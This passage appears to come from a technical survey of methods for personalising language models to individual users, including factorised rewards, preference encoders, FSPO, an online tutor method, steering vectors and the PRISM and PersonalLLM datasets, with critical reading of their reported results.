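Better questions can also reduce the number of choices needed. Shenfeld and colleagues select the pair of responses about which the model is most uncertain, given the questions it has already asked. They measure the uncertainty by

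$$\sqrt{\Delta^{\top} H^{-1} \Delta}, \qquad H = \sum_{s} \sigma'(w \cdot \Delta_s)\,\Delta_s \Delta_s^{\top} + \beta I$$

The matrix $H$ measures how much the earlier questions $\Delta_s$ revealed in each direction, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function, and $\beta$ here is the strength of the penalty on large weights. In the patient's case, the first question revealed something about the direction (−1, 1) and nothing about (1, 1), so the rule would next compare an explanation that is both technical and warm with one that is neither. In the paper's tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

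### When a person's taste lies outside the features

A reward built from these features can't represent a preference about something that none of them measures. Suppose the patient hates bullet points, but no feature registers them. Two explanations that differ only in their bullet points then have the same feature values, so $\Delta = 0$ and the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever her weights are. Collecting more of her choices won't help, because adaptation changes only her weights and leaves the features frozen.

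The model may also infer the wrong preference. If the bulleted explanations she rejected happened to be technical, it will infer that she dislikes technical detail and give her simpler explanations, some of them with bullet points.

A linear reward can also fail to represent a preference even when the relevant feature is present. If the only relevant feature is length, the reward always favours either the longest response or the shortest, so it can't represent someone who wants a medium-length answer. That would take another feature, such as closeness to 200 words. An alternative called PAL represents each person as an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it, which suits such preferences better.

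LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative, which further narrows the range of tastes it can represent. A weight can't reverse a feature, so a model that serves both users who like technical detail and users who dislike it needs one feature that rewards it and another that penalises it. If every feature favours the same response, the model predicts that every user will prefer that response. Barreto and colleagues describe the loss of flexibility as slight, which is reasonable if there are enough features to cover opposite tastes.

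Adding features is the obvious remedy, but each one adds another weight to estimate. With 40 choices from each simulated user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six features. Barreto and colleagues point out that a model with too many features can turn into a separate reward model for each training user, with nothing general that applies to a new one.

### How the three versions compare

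The versions differ mainly in how they obtain the features and limit the weights.

| | Reward-feature model | LoRe | PReF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the features | A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained on the choices | A linear map applied to the frozen internal representation of an existing reward model | A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the choices |
| Number of features | 32 in most comparisons | 2 to 50, chosen by validation | 6 or 8 |
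| User weights | Any numbers | Non-negative, adding up to 1 | Any numbers, with a penalty on large ones |
| Questions for a new user | Random | Random, or whatever choices exist | Selected for uncertainty |
| New users in the main tests | 500 simulated | 1,000 simulated, 20 paid annotators, 643 PRISM participants | Simulated users and 28 volunteers |
| Choices from each new user | 10 to 30 | 9, 50 or about 4 | 5 to 20 |

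LoRe has by far the fewest parameters to train, about 51,000 with 10 features and 1,000 training users. Variational preference learning (VPL), an alternative that uses a network to turn a person's choices into a description of that person, has about 2.4 million in the same experiments.

But small adjustments to an existing reward model may not be enough. Barreto and colleagues took their pooled reward model and refitted only its last layer, using ten choices from each new user. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 62.9%, while the reward-feature model reached 70.5%. They conclude that features learned without knowing who made each choice don't capture how people differ. The test doesn't quite establish this, because ten choices are very few for fitting the layer's 1,024 weights per user, and the reward-feature model had only 32. LoRe also uses representations that an existing reward model learned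 without regard to individual users, but it uses choices linked to users to learn which few combinations of those representations matter.

Bose and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. The table shows accuracy on new users. The pooled model, VPL and PAL used the same frozen representations as LoRe.

| Data | Choices per new user | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very different users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
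| PersonalLLM, more similar users | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 choices per training user | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 choices per training user | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM results are the least informative. That dataset scores each response with ten existing reward models, and Bose and colleagues simulated each user by taking a weighted average of the ten scores, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The test pairs were also easy, since each contained the user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. Barreto and colleagues also built their simulated users to be linear. In a further test, they used existing reward models as the users and held out one each time. After they removed the examples on which the reward models mostly agreed,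 the reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases.

LoRe's advantage was smaller on the Reddit choices, which came from real annotators. It beat the pooled model by 6.2 points when each training user supplied 100 choices, but by only 2.4 points when each supplied 150, mostly because the pooled model improved. Each group had only 20 people, so the result may depend a good deal on who they were.

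The strongest result for the approach comes from PRISM, which has many real participants. But a gain of ten points from about four choices per person is surprisingly large, given that Barreto and colleagues' simulated users needed more than five choices before personalisation helped at all. The gain also differs from later findings on other data. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared several of these methods by having each pick the best of 64 drafts and measuring how closely the chosen draft's wording matched a reference text. VPL was the strongest of the factorised methods tested, which included LoRe and PReF.

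Adaptation can make a model worse. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) adapted several reward models to five simulated PersonalLLM users, using 50 choices from each user. Two of the models, which combine the scores of several specialised components, became less accurate. A single pooled reward model averaged 92.4% on the same users, so there was little room to improve.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF mostly on users played by GPT-4o. In one dataset, each of 84 simulated users had two traits, such as liking concise and formal answers. With five choices, PReF scored 77% and VPL 78%, but with 20 choices PReF reached 85% while VPL reached 80%. PAL reached only 61%. (The paper's text describes these figures as measures of how well the model ranks response pairs, but the table's caption calls them win rates.) The researchers couldn't use PRISM's original choices because its participants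 didn't judge the same responses, so they had GPT-4o play the participants and make new choices. LoRe learned from the original choices, which suggests that overlapping judgements help PReF's starting procedure but aren't essential to the approach.

They also ran a small study in which 28 volunteers each made 15 choices that set their weights, then 15 between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalised revision of it. Volunteers preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some preferred them almost every time, while others were close to indifferent, perhaps because the features covered only a few traits. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, and the study didn't test revisions chosen with somebody else's weights, so some of the gain may have come from changes that most of these volunteers would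 have liked.

### More people or more choices from each

A developer who can afford 1,000 choices could collect one from each of 1,000 people or 50 from each of 20. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that favours the first option. Let $m$ be the number of people and $n$ the number of choices from each. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap between a model's average loss on the training data, $L_S$, and its true average loss, $L_D$, satisfies

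$$|L_D - L_S| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies among one person's choices, on average, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. The proof rescales the loss to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.04, $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05. One choice from each of 1,000 people gives a bound of 0.02. Fifty choices from each of 20 people give a bound of 0.15, and unlimited choices from the same 20 people would lower it only to 0.148. More choices per person reduce only the first variance term. Reducing the second requires more people, because 20 people may be unrepresentative however well the developer knows their preferences.

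The bound concerns how well a given model's training loss reflects its true loss, not whether the data can reveal anyone's weights, so it doesn't imply that one choice per person is enough to build a factorised reward model. To apply the bound to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as part of the model, so every person also has to supply the choices used for fitting. A second bound, for the best model that training can find, adds a term that grows with the variety of models under consideration. In practice, it is better to recruit many people and ask each of them enough questions to fit their weights, but not many more.

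In their experiments, accuracy on new users rose as the number of raters grew from 20 to 100, which agrees with the bound. But they kept the number of choices per rater roughly constant, so the total amount of training data grew too. They didn't compare having more raters with having more choices per rater for a fixed total number of choices.

### Turning a personal reward into personal text

A personal reward only scores text. The simplest way to produce text from it is reranking, which applies best-of-N sampling to one user's reward. The language model writes $N$ candidates, and the system keeps

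$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i}\; w_u \cdot \phi(x, y_i)$$

Barreto and colleagues reranked up to 40 responses from two Gemma models, using weights fitted to 30 choices. As the number of candidates grew, simulated users increasingly preferred the personalised pick to the one chosen by the pooled model. Reranking also works with models whose parameters and token probabilities are private. Shenfeld and colleagues, in their study with volunteers, had GPT-4o write revisions with randomly assigned traits, then used each person's weights to choose among them.

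The system has to generate $N$ drafts for every answer and run each one through the feature network. If two people send the same prompt, the system can reuse the drafts and their features, since only the final multiplication depends on the user. Barreto and colleagues also see a safety advantage, because if the language model writes only accurate and acceptable drafts, reranking mostly affects matters of taste. But if no draft suits the person, reranking can't create one, so the system may need random traits or other sources of variety.

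Guided decoding uses the reward while the model is writing. For each feature $k$, a value function $V_k$ estimates how much of that feature the finished response will have, given the text so far. The system then favours tokens that lead towards what the user likes:

$$\pi_u(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_{uk}\, V_k(x, y_{\le t})\right)$$

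Here $y_t$ is the next token and $\beta$ again sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Because the weights enter only as multipliers, one set of value functions can serve every user. Shenfeld and colleagues used a method of this kind with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A language model playing the PRISM participants judged its responses better than unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Responses written with the participants' own system prompts won 61.9% of the time.

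Guided decoding can steer a response from the first token and doesn't depend on the model first producing a suitable draft, but it requires access to token probabilities and extra computation at every step. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* lists this overhead as an obstacle to fast, high-volume services, along with the method's limited transparency and its sensitivity to adversarial inputs.

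A developer can also put the preferences into the language model's own weights. Bose and colleagues show how to train one policy $\pi_k$ for each feature and combine them, though their experiments tested only predictions of people's choices, not generated text. If the user weights add up to 1, the exact solution from preference training implies that the best policy for user $u$ is

$$\pi_u(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_{uk}}$$

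Suppose the pathology line has only two possible explanations, one plain and one technical. One policy gives the plain one 90% of the time, and another gives the technical one 90% of the time. For a patient with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined policy gives the plain one 75% of the time. The formula applies to whole responses, so using it one token at a time is an approximation. The system also has to store the separate policies and, if it combines their probabilities during generation, run all of them for each token. With 50 features, that would take a lot of memory and computation.

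The last option is a single policy that takes the user weights as an input, $\pi(y \mid x, w_u)$. The developer trains it on many sets of weights and rewards each response according to the weights the policy was given. The language model then needs no further training for a new user, and generating a response takes about as much compute as with an ordinary model. Most of the compute goes into the initial training, which has to cover the range of tastes that users may have, and the policy may respond poorly to weights unlike those it was trained on. If the developer later adds a feature for bullet points, the policy has to be retrained to use it, while a reranker can apply the feature as soon as the patient's new weight is known.

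## Adapting one model to a person from examples, prompts or steering vectors

A developer can also adapt a model to a patient without first learning a shared set of reward features. The system may be able to infer what kind of user she is from her past choices, and it can keep learning as she uses it. Someone can describe her in the prompt. A developer with access to the model's activations can add a steering vector at a strength that suits her.

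### Inferring the type of user from past choices

In the earlier example, 60% of users are direct and 40% are cautious, and each type picks its own answer 90% of the time. A cautious choice is therefore nine times as likely from a cautious user as from a direct one, and a direct choice is nine times less likely. After $c$ cautious and $d$ direct choices, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a new user is the cautious type:

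$$\frac{P(\text{cautious type} \mid \text{choices})}{P(\text{direct type} \mid \text{choices})} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 9^{\,c-d}$$

Before she chooses anything, the probability is 40%. One cautious choice raises it to 86%, and three raise it to 99.8%. One choice of each kind leaves it at 40%.

This confidence is justified only if the population has just these two types. Suppose a patient has no preference and picks at random. If she makes six cautious choices and four direct ones, the formula gives a 98% probability that she is the cautious type. This kind of inference is fast because it assumes that new people resemble earlier ones, but it can assign a high probability to a wrong conclusion about someone who doesn't.

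With real users, the developer doesn't know what types of user there are or how common each type is. Three methods learn equivalent information from data that records which user made each choice. They hide some of each person's choices and train a network to predict the hidden choices from the rest.

**Variational preference learning (VPL).** Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a short list of numbers, $z$. An encoder network reads a set $C_u$ of the user's choices and gives a probability distribution $q(z \mid C_u)$ over these numbers. A second network computes a reward that depends on $z$. Training adjusts both to maximise

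$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C_u)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+, z) - r(x, y^-, z)\big)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

averaged over users and their choices. The first term is high when the $z$ inferred from some of a person's choices predicts her others. The second is a penalty for moving away from $p(z)$, a prior that is the same for everyone, so the encoder should move only when the choices justify it. The reward network can combine $z$ with a response in any way it learns, so it isn't limited to the weighted sums of factorised rewards.

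In the language experiments, Poddar and colleagues simulated two users from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for several qualities. One always chose the more helpful response, and the other always chose the more honest one. Given two to eight of a user's choices, a VPL reward model built on Llama 2 7B correctly predicted 76.4% of that user's other choices, while a pooled model predicted 47.2%.

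The pooled model could not have done much better. The researchers kept only pairs on which the two users disagreed, so any single ranking was right for one user and wrong for the other. The users' choices also came from a pool of only 16 questions, which makes it easier to learn what each answer reveals. In a test that used the older GPT-2 and four simulated users who agreed on some pairs, VPL had a smaller advantage, scoring 61.5% against the pooled model's 53.5%. VPL still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the choices given to the encoder were wrong. The language experiments tested predictions, not generated text.

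Training can also easily fail to personalize the model. If the encoder gives every user the prior, the penalty is zero and the reward network can learn to ignore $z$, which turns VPL back into a pooled model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that this collapse happens when there are few choices per user and the reward network is very flexible. To help the encoder distinguish between people, they add fictitious annotators whose preferences reverse those of real ones. They report less collapse and better predictions.

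**Neural processes.** Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use a simpler encoder. One network $h_1$ turns each choice into a list of numbers, and another, $h_2$, processes their average:

$$z_u = h_2\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_1(y_j^+, y_j^-)\right)$$

Because of the averaging, the encoder accepts any number of choices in any order. In each training step, the program picks a user, splits some of her choices into a context set and a target set, and makes the target choices more probable given the context. The version presented gives a single $z_u$ instead of a distribution and has no penalty for moving away from a prior.

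They first tested it on an artificial problem in which the options are numbers between 0 and 1. Two equally common types of user agree about the lower half of the range. In the upper half, one type prefers larger numbers and the other prefers smaller ones. If the options are spread evenly, the two types disagree on half of all pairs, so a model that doesn't know the user's type can get at most 75% right. Choices contain no noise, so one choice on a disputed pair identifies the type. Exact inference from the user's choices on $N$ random pairs would be right with probability $1 - \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2^{-N}$.

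| Choices from the user | Trained model | Exact inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | almost 100% |

The network learns to infer the type, but it needs about three choices to do as well as exact inference would with one. This is a considerable loss on such a simple problem, with only two types and noise-free choices.

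Kobalczyk and colleagues also apply the idea directly to the language model. A network takes some of a user's choices as input and produces multipliers $\tau_u$ for the model's weights, $\theta' = \theta \odot \tau_u$, where $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. They train the whole system with the DPO loss on the user's other choices. A new user then gets an adapted model without further training or a separate reward model. Training takes more memory, and they reduced the maximum context from ten choices to six in their UltraFeedback experiment.

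**Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO).** Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, need no separate encoder, because they put the user's earlier choices into the prompt as text. Let $\tilde{x}$ be a prompt that contains both these choices and a new question. They fine-tune the language model to minimise

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid \tilde{x})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid \tilde{x})} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid \tilde{x})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid \tilde{x})}$$

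$h$ measures how much more the training has favoured the response this user prefers than the one she rejects. The DPO loss always falls as $h$ grows, whereas this loss, known as IPO, is lowest at a fixed value of $h$. Training repeats this over many users, so the model learns how to use a person's choices, not just which responses are popular. In one variant, the model first writes a description of the user, then answers with that description in its context.

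Singh and colleagues generated over a million preferences with language models. For general questions, they invented 1,500 personas and had a model choose between responses on each persona's behalf. Many personas were too vague to determine a choice, so the same one might prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. They therefore had GPT-4o extend the descriptions until the choices were consistent. This reduced the entropy of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13, where 0 means that a persona always makes the same choice and 0.69 means that it chooses at random.

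They trained Llama 3.2 3B, then used a language model to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on questions and personas that weren't in the training data.

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| User's choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| True persona in the prompt, no training | 90.9% |

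The IPO row appears to be ordinary preference training that doesn't use the individual's choices. IPO gained 22.4 points over the original model, and FSPO gained 32.6. If so, more than two-thirds of FSPO's gain could come from answers that most personas liked better. The difference of about ten points is a better estimate of what the personal examples added than the full 32.6. The written description added almost eight more.

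The same question applies to their study with 50 people recruited online. Participants first chose between pairs of responses, then compared personalised answers with ordinary ones on 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO to the original model 68% of the time, and to a model fine-tuned on varied responses 72% of the time. But neither comparison model had been trained on pooled preferences, so it's unclear whether participants preferred FSPO's answers because they suited them personally or because they were better in general. Singh and colleagues also used only harmless topics, such as travel, and left out questions about values.

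### Learning while the person uses the system

These methods start with a large collection of other people's choices, while the method in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, October 2026) starts with none. Students come to an AI tutor one after another, and each asks 24 questions. For every question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. The student sees both answers and chooses one. Each style is a system prompt, so the language model itself never changes.

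The aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the total difference in value between the student's best available answer and each of the two answers on screen. A bad answer therefore adds to regret even if it helps reveal her taste.

The method, called CODuel, represents a student by seven weights. Six measure how much she likes each style in general, and the seventh measures how closely her choices follow an automatic score of how well a style suits the question. She might therefore get a proof when she asks about a definition and numbered steps when she asks for a calculation.

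CODuel starts each new student from a prior based on other users. The prior describes the student population as a mixture of clusters, each with an average set of weights and a spread around it, and CODuel refits it after each session. Each choice the new student makes shifts the weights within every cluster and makes some clusters more probable than others, as in the example with direct and cautious users.

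The mixture also includes a very broad cluster for students unlike any seen so far. After $n$ students, this cluster's share is at least $20/(20+n)$, which is half after 20 students and about 5% after 350. As a further safeguard, CODuel uses the mixture only after at least eight sessions, and only if the mixture has predicted earlier students' choices better than a simple learner that treats each student separately.

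The student decides what to ask, so the system can learn faster only by choosing which two answers to show for comparison. For each pair, CODuel adds the expected regret of showing it now to the expected regret over the rest of the session, given what the comparison would reveal.

For example, suppose there are three styles: direct, balanced and cautious. A direct user values them at 1, 0.7 and 0, and a cautious user values them at 0, 0.7 and 1. The only information available about a new user is that they have a 60% chance of being direct.

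| Pair shown now | Expected regret now | Expected regret on each later question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and balanced | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Direct and cautious | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The second pair is certain to include an answer she dislikes, but the system learns much more about her from her choice. The last column assumes that the system learns nothing further and that she picks between the direct and cautious answers as consistently as before. The first pair has the lower total if one question is left after this one, but the second has the lower total if two or more are left.

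This planning hardly mattered. On the students used for development, it lowered regret by only 0.5% compared with always showing the pair that looked best at the moment, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The benefit came mainly from having a good prior, and a single cluster worked as well as several, provided that it described how much students vary.

The table shows results for three groups of 350 simulated sessions on new topics. A score of 0 means no better than randomly chosen pairs of styles, and 100 would mean showing the student's two best styles on every question. Students in the last group were also given odd preferences, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

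| Method | Eight new profiles | Mixed traits | Mixed traits with quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning each student separately | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best competing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed pair for each student, chosen in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |

Sharing between students helped more as more students arrived. It lowered regret per student by 14% to 16% in the first quarter of arrivals and by 27% to 31% in the last. Even with 24 choices from each student and several hundred earlier students to learn from, CODuel did much worse than a single pair of styles chosen in hindsight for each student. The scores cover whole sessions of 24 questions, so they don't show how many questions the tutor needs before it becomes useful.

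A language model played all the students. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons, and the model agreed with one of them 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the two agreed with each other 70% of the time. This supports using the model as a stand-in for a described student, but real students may be less consistent, or get tired of reading two answers to every question. Puech and colleagues also point out that the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches her most.

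### Prompts, profiles and stored memory

A written description can adapt a model without any training. It can include facts that no comparison of two answers would reveal, such as a patient's diagnosis or the name of her drug. The person can also read and correct it, which she can't do with the numbers in $z$.

In the FSPO experiments, the untrained model did far better when its prompt contained the true persona than when it contained a set of that persona's choices. It could follow a description but was poor at inferring one from examples. Both results need careful interpretation because the judge was given the same persona as the model, and GPT-4o had already extended that persona to settle the relevant choices, making it a more complete account of someone's tastes than any real user provides.

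Examples in the prompt worked better when the trait was easy to recognise. In a test of explanations for people with different educational backgrounds, an untrained model given examples won 81.4% of comparisons, against 91.8% for FSPO. More examples didn't always help. In a test with film and book reviews, going from four to eight raised the untrained model's win rate from 66.6% to 69.1% for one group of simulated users and lowered it from 61.9% to 59.1% for another.

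People can write their own descriptions, but they may not know what to put in them. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu et al., 2025) gives the example of a woman on a low income who asks for a restaurant where she can treat herself and gets a list of Michelin-starred places. To prevent this, she would have to know how her idea of a treat differs from the one the model assumes. Many preferences are relative in this way, and few people know how their taste for luxury compares with the average.

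A system with stored memory keeps things a person has said, retrieves those that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt, so she doesn't have to repeat herself. On the first day, it has no memories to retrieve. Later, an accurate memory can stop matching what she wants. For example, a patient who wanted gentle wording in the week of her diagnosis may want plain survival figures a month later.

The people Bo and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much a chatbot should remember. One compared using a chatbot without personalisation to a chat with a stranger, such as a barista. Another didn't want a question from a month ago to affect today's conversation. Many said their preferences changed even during the study's short tasks. So a memory system has to identify both what a preference is and when it applies, and a longer history doesn't solve the second problem.

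### Steering vectors with a personal strength

Bo and colleagues propose leaving the prompt unchanged and letting each person set the strength of a steering vector. They built vectors for preferences such as cost, which ranges from budget to luxury, by training linear classifiers on the model's activations for 50 to 80 example responses at each end of the range. A user's profile is one number for each preference.

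They compared three chatbots, each with a different way of setting that number, against an ordinary chatbot that people could influence only by typing. All four used Gemma 2 9B. Each of the 14 participants tried all four, using each one for a different task, such as choosing a present or planning a holiday.

- SELECT has a slider from −100 to 100.
- CALIBRATE shows two answers with different strengths, asks which is better, and moves the less preferred strength towards the other. It stops after two or three rounds.
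- LEARN has no separate control. It estimates from each message how dissatisfied the user is and in which direction she wants to go, and changes the strength accordingly.

Participants rated their own preferences beforehand. The table shows how well those ratings correlate with the steering strengths reached with each interface and with the content of the replies. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

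| Interface | Strength had the right direction | Average error of the strength | Correlation of replies with strength | Correlation of replies with stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 86% | 27.8 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| CALIBRATE | 86% | 41.4 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| LEARN | 57% | 50.1 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Typing only | – | – | – | 0.03 |

LEARN got the direction right only slightly more often than chance, and the correlation between its replies and people's stated preferences was not statistically significant. In an earlier test with simulated users, the learned steering had already failed to clearly beat ordinary conversation on this same model.

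CALIBRATE's replies matched people's stated preferences best but had almost no relation to the steering strength, so steering can't easily explain the match. What participants typed may have produced much of it. One man's calibration ended at −75, a strong preference for budget options, but he then asked for diamond studs and designer brands.

The comparison with typing is also weaker than it looks. Everyone used the ordinary chatbot first, so they had more practice by the time they used the steerable ones. The correlations treat each message as a separate observation, though all the messages come from 14 people. Participants rated only CALIBRATE significantly more satisfying than typing. The paper also reports that people were more satisfied with their favourite steerable chatbot than with the ordinary one, but choosing the best of three for each person would tend to produce a gap even if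 all four chatbots were equally good.

Six people preferred SELECT, five LEARN and three CALIBRATE. LEARN was more popular than expected from its accuracy because some people found it natural to just talk. Others wanted direct control, or found little meaning in a number such as "35% budget".

### Combining several vectors for each user

A single slider covers one preference. In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, Diaconescu (2026), in *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, combined several directions, using weights for each user:

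$$v_u = \sum_{j=1}^{4} w_{uj}\, v_j$$

This has the same form as a factorised reward, but the sum changes the model's activations instead of producing a score. The four directions concern toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats. The thesis used Llama 3.1 8B and choices from PRISM, and measured the difference in toxicity between the model's reply and the response the participant had preferred.

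The first test used a single vector for the whole population. At a strength of 0.3, it reduced the average error by 31%, though this wasn't statistically significant. At 0.6, the reduction was smaller but significant ($p = 0.007$), and scores on a general knowledge test didn't fall. Almost all the improvement came from sensitive or borderline prompts. At a strength of 2, the text collapsed into repetition.

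Diaconescu then tried two ways of setting personal weights. The first combined a participant's ratings with automatic toxicity scores for the responses. For the second, Diaconescu used a Bradley–Terry model to fit four numbers per person to 26,762 PRISM choices. Diaconescu tested whether steering raised the probability of the person's preferred response more than that of the rejected one, which would happen half the time by chance.

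| Vector | Share of cases moved in the right direction |
|---|---|
| One vector for the population | 54.3% |
| Weights from ratings and toxicity scores | 59.9% |
| Weights fitted to choices | 55.3% |

With 197 cases, each figure has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the thesis can't show that personal weights beat the population vector. The population vector also had the lowest error on the toxicity measure. Only its result at 0.6 remained significant after correction for the number of settings tested.

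The fitted weights may have been unreliable from the start. The model reproduced 98.1% of the choices used to fit it. People are likely to be less consistent than that, so the model probably learned a good deal of noise. It reached only 55.3% even though it was fitted to the complete choice history, which presumably included the test cases.

The model was hardly steered for some users, because their positive and negative weights cancelled. The average vector made from fitted weights was about 25 times shorter than the population vector. Diaconescu suggests that a short vector reflects weak evidence about a person, so it is appropriate to steer the model less for them. But the thesis rescales each person's weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, which removes most information about how strong the evidence was. A person with firm but opposing preferences could also end up with a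 short vector. Making all the vectors equally long didn't solve the problem, because the text then broke down at a strength of 1.

### How the routes compare

The table includes factorised rewards for comparison. The amounts of data are those used in the experiments, and are not minimum requirements.

| Route | Data from each person | What the system stores for her | Access to the language model | Unusual users |
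|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised reward | About 4 to 50 choices | A few weights | None for reranking | Can't represent a taste outside the features |
| Encoder (VPL, neural processes) | 1 to 10 choices | Her choices or a short list of numbers | None for reranking; weights for the version that rescales them | Likely to treat her as the nearest familiar type |
| FSPO | 4 or 8 choices in the review test | Her choices as text | Weights, for one round of training | Depends on how varied the training users were |
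| CODuel | One choice per question, 24 in all | Her choices and estimates of seven weights | None beyond setting the prompt | Keeps a broad prior for her, but can offer only six styles |
| Prompt, profile or memory | A description or a history | Readable text | None beyond setting the prompt | Can describe any taste she can put into words |
| Steering vectors | A slider setting, a few comparisons or a longer history | One number per direction | Activations, at every use | Can move only along existing directions, and opposing weights may cancel |

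For someone with an unusual but clear wish, such as the patient who hates bullet points, stating it in a sentence is both the easiest method and the best. An encoder would need to have been trained on data from similar people. Learning from her choices is more useful for preferences she can't easily describe, and it works better if those preferences are common. The two methods also combine well. FSPO worked best when the model turned choices into a written description, which a person can check before the system uses it.

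Few of these methods are distillation in the technical sense of training a model to reproduce a teacher model's output. VPL and neural processes learn to predict choices, CODuel updates estimates of a student's weights, and the two steering projects compute directions from contrasting examples.

FSPO is a borderline case of context distillation. In the experiments, a language model given the full persona made the choices, and the trained model learned to predict them from a few examples without the persona. The trained model therefore learned how another model simulates people's choices. The same objective would also work on choices made by people, and would then involve no teacher.

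## How well personalisation works with real people

Gârbacea's case for personal models relies partly on LaMP, a benchmark on which personalised models beat unpersonalised ones by 15% to 30%. Such tests check whether a model's output matches what a particular user produced. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, point out that this assumes a model can't write anything better than the user did. The tests also leave out the user's opinion of the output. Of the 31 papers on personalisation that Balepur and colleagues surveyed from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, only two ran studies with real end users.

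To compare a personalised model with a shared one, researchers need either records of which person made each choice or simulated people whose choices a program can compute.

### Recorded people and simulated people

PRISM is the best-known personalisation dataset collected from real people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants in late 2023. Each participant first answered a survey about their background and values, and wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. They then held about six conversations. For each opening prompt, they saw up to four replies from different models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The program recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. A pseudonymous identifier links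 every score to the participant's survey answers, and the average participant gave about 46 scores.

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone wrote in English. The researchers asked for two conversations about values and two about controversial subjects, so the data probably contains more disagreement than ordinary chats do. They also told the models to keep replies under 50 words, so the data reveals little about who likes long answers.

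PRISM supports part of Gârbacea's claim. Among American participants, even the most popular of the 21 models had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared beside three others chosen at random, so no single model suited most people best. But participants were choosing between ready-made models, so the result doesn't show that adapting one of them to each person would have pleased people more.

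All the users in PersonalLLM are simulated. Each is an existing reward model or, as in Bose and colleagues' experiments, a weighted mixture of these models. Suppose one reward model scores a short reply 2 and a long reply 1, while another scores them 0 and 3. A simulated user that weights the two models 0.8 and 0.2 scores the short reply 1.6 and the long one 1.4, so it prefers the short one. A user that weights the models equally scores the replies 1 and 2, so it prefers the long one.

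Simulated users can make any number of choices without contradicting themselves, and the researcher knows their true tastes. This makes them useful for checking whether a method can recover a known preference. They can't show whether real people's tastes have the same form, or whether a real person would notice the difference personalisation makes.

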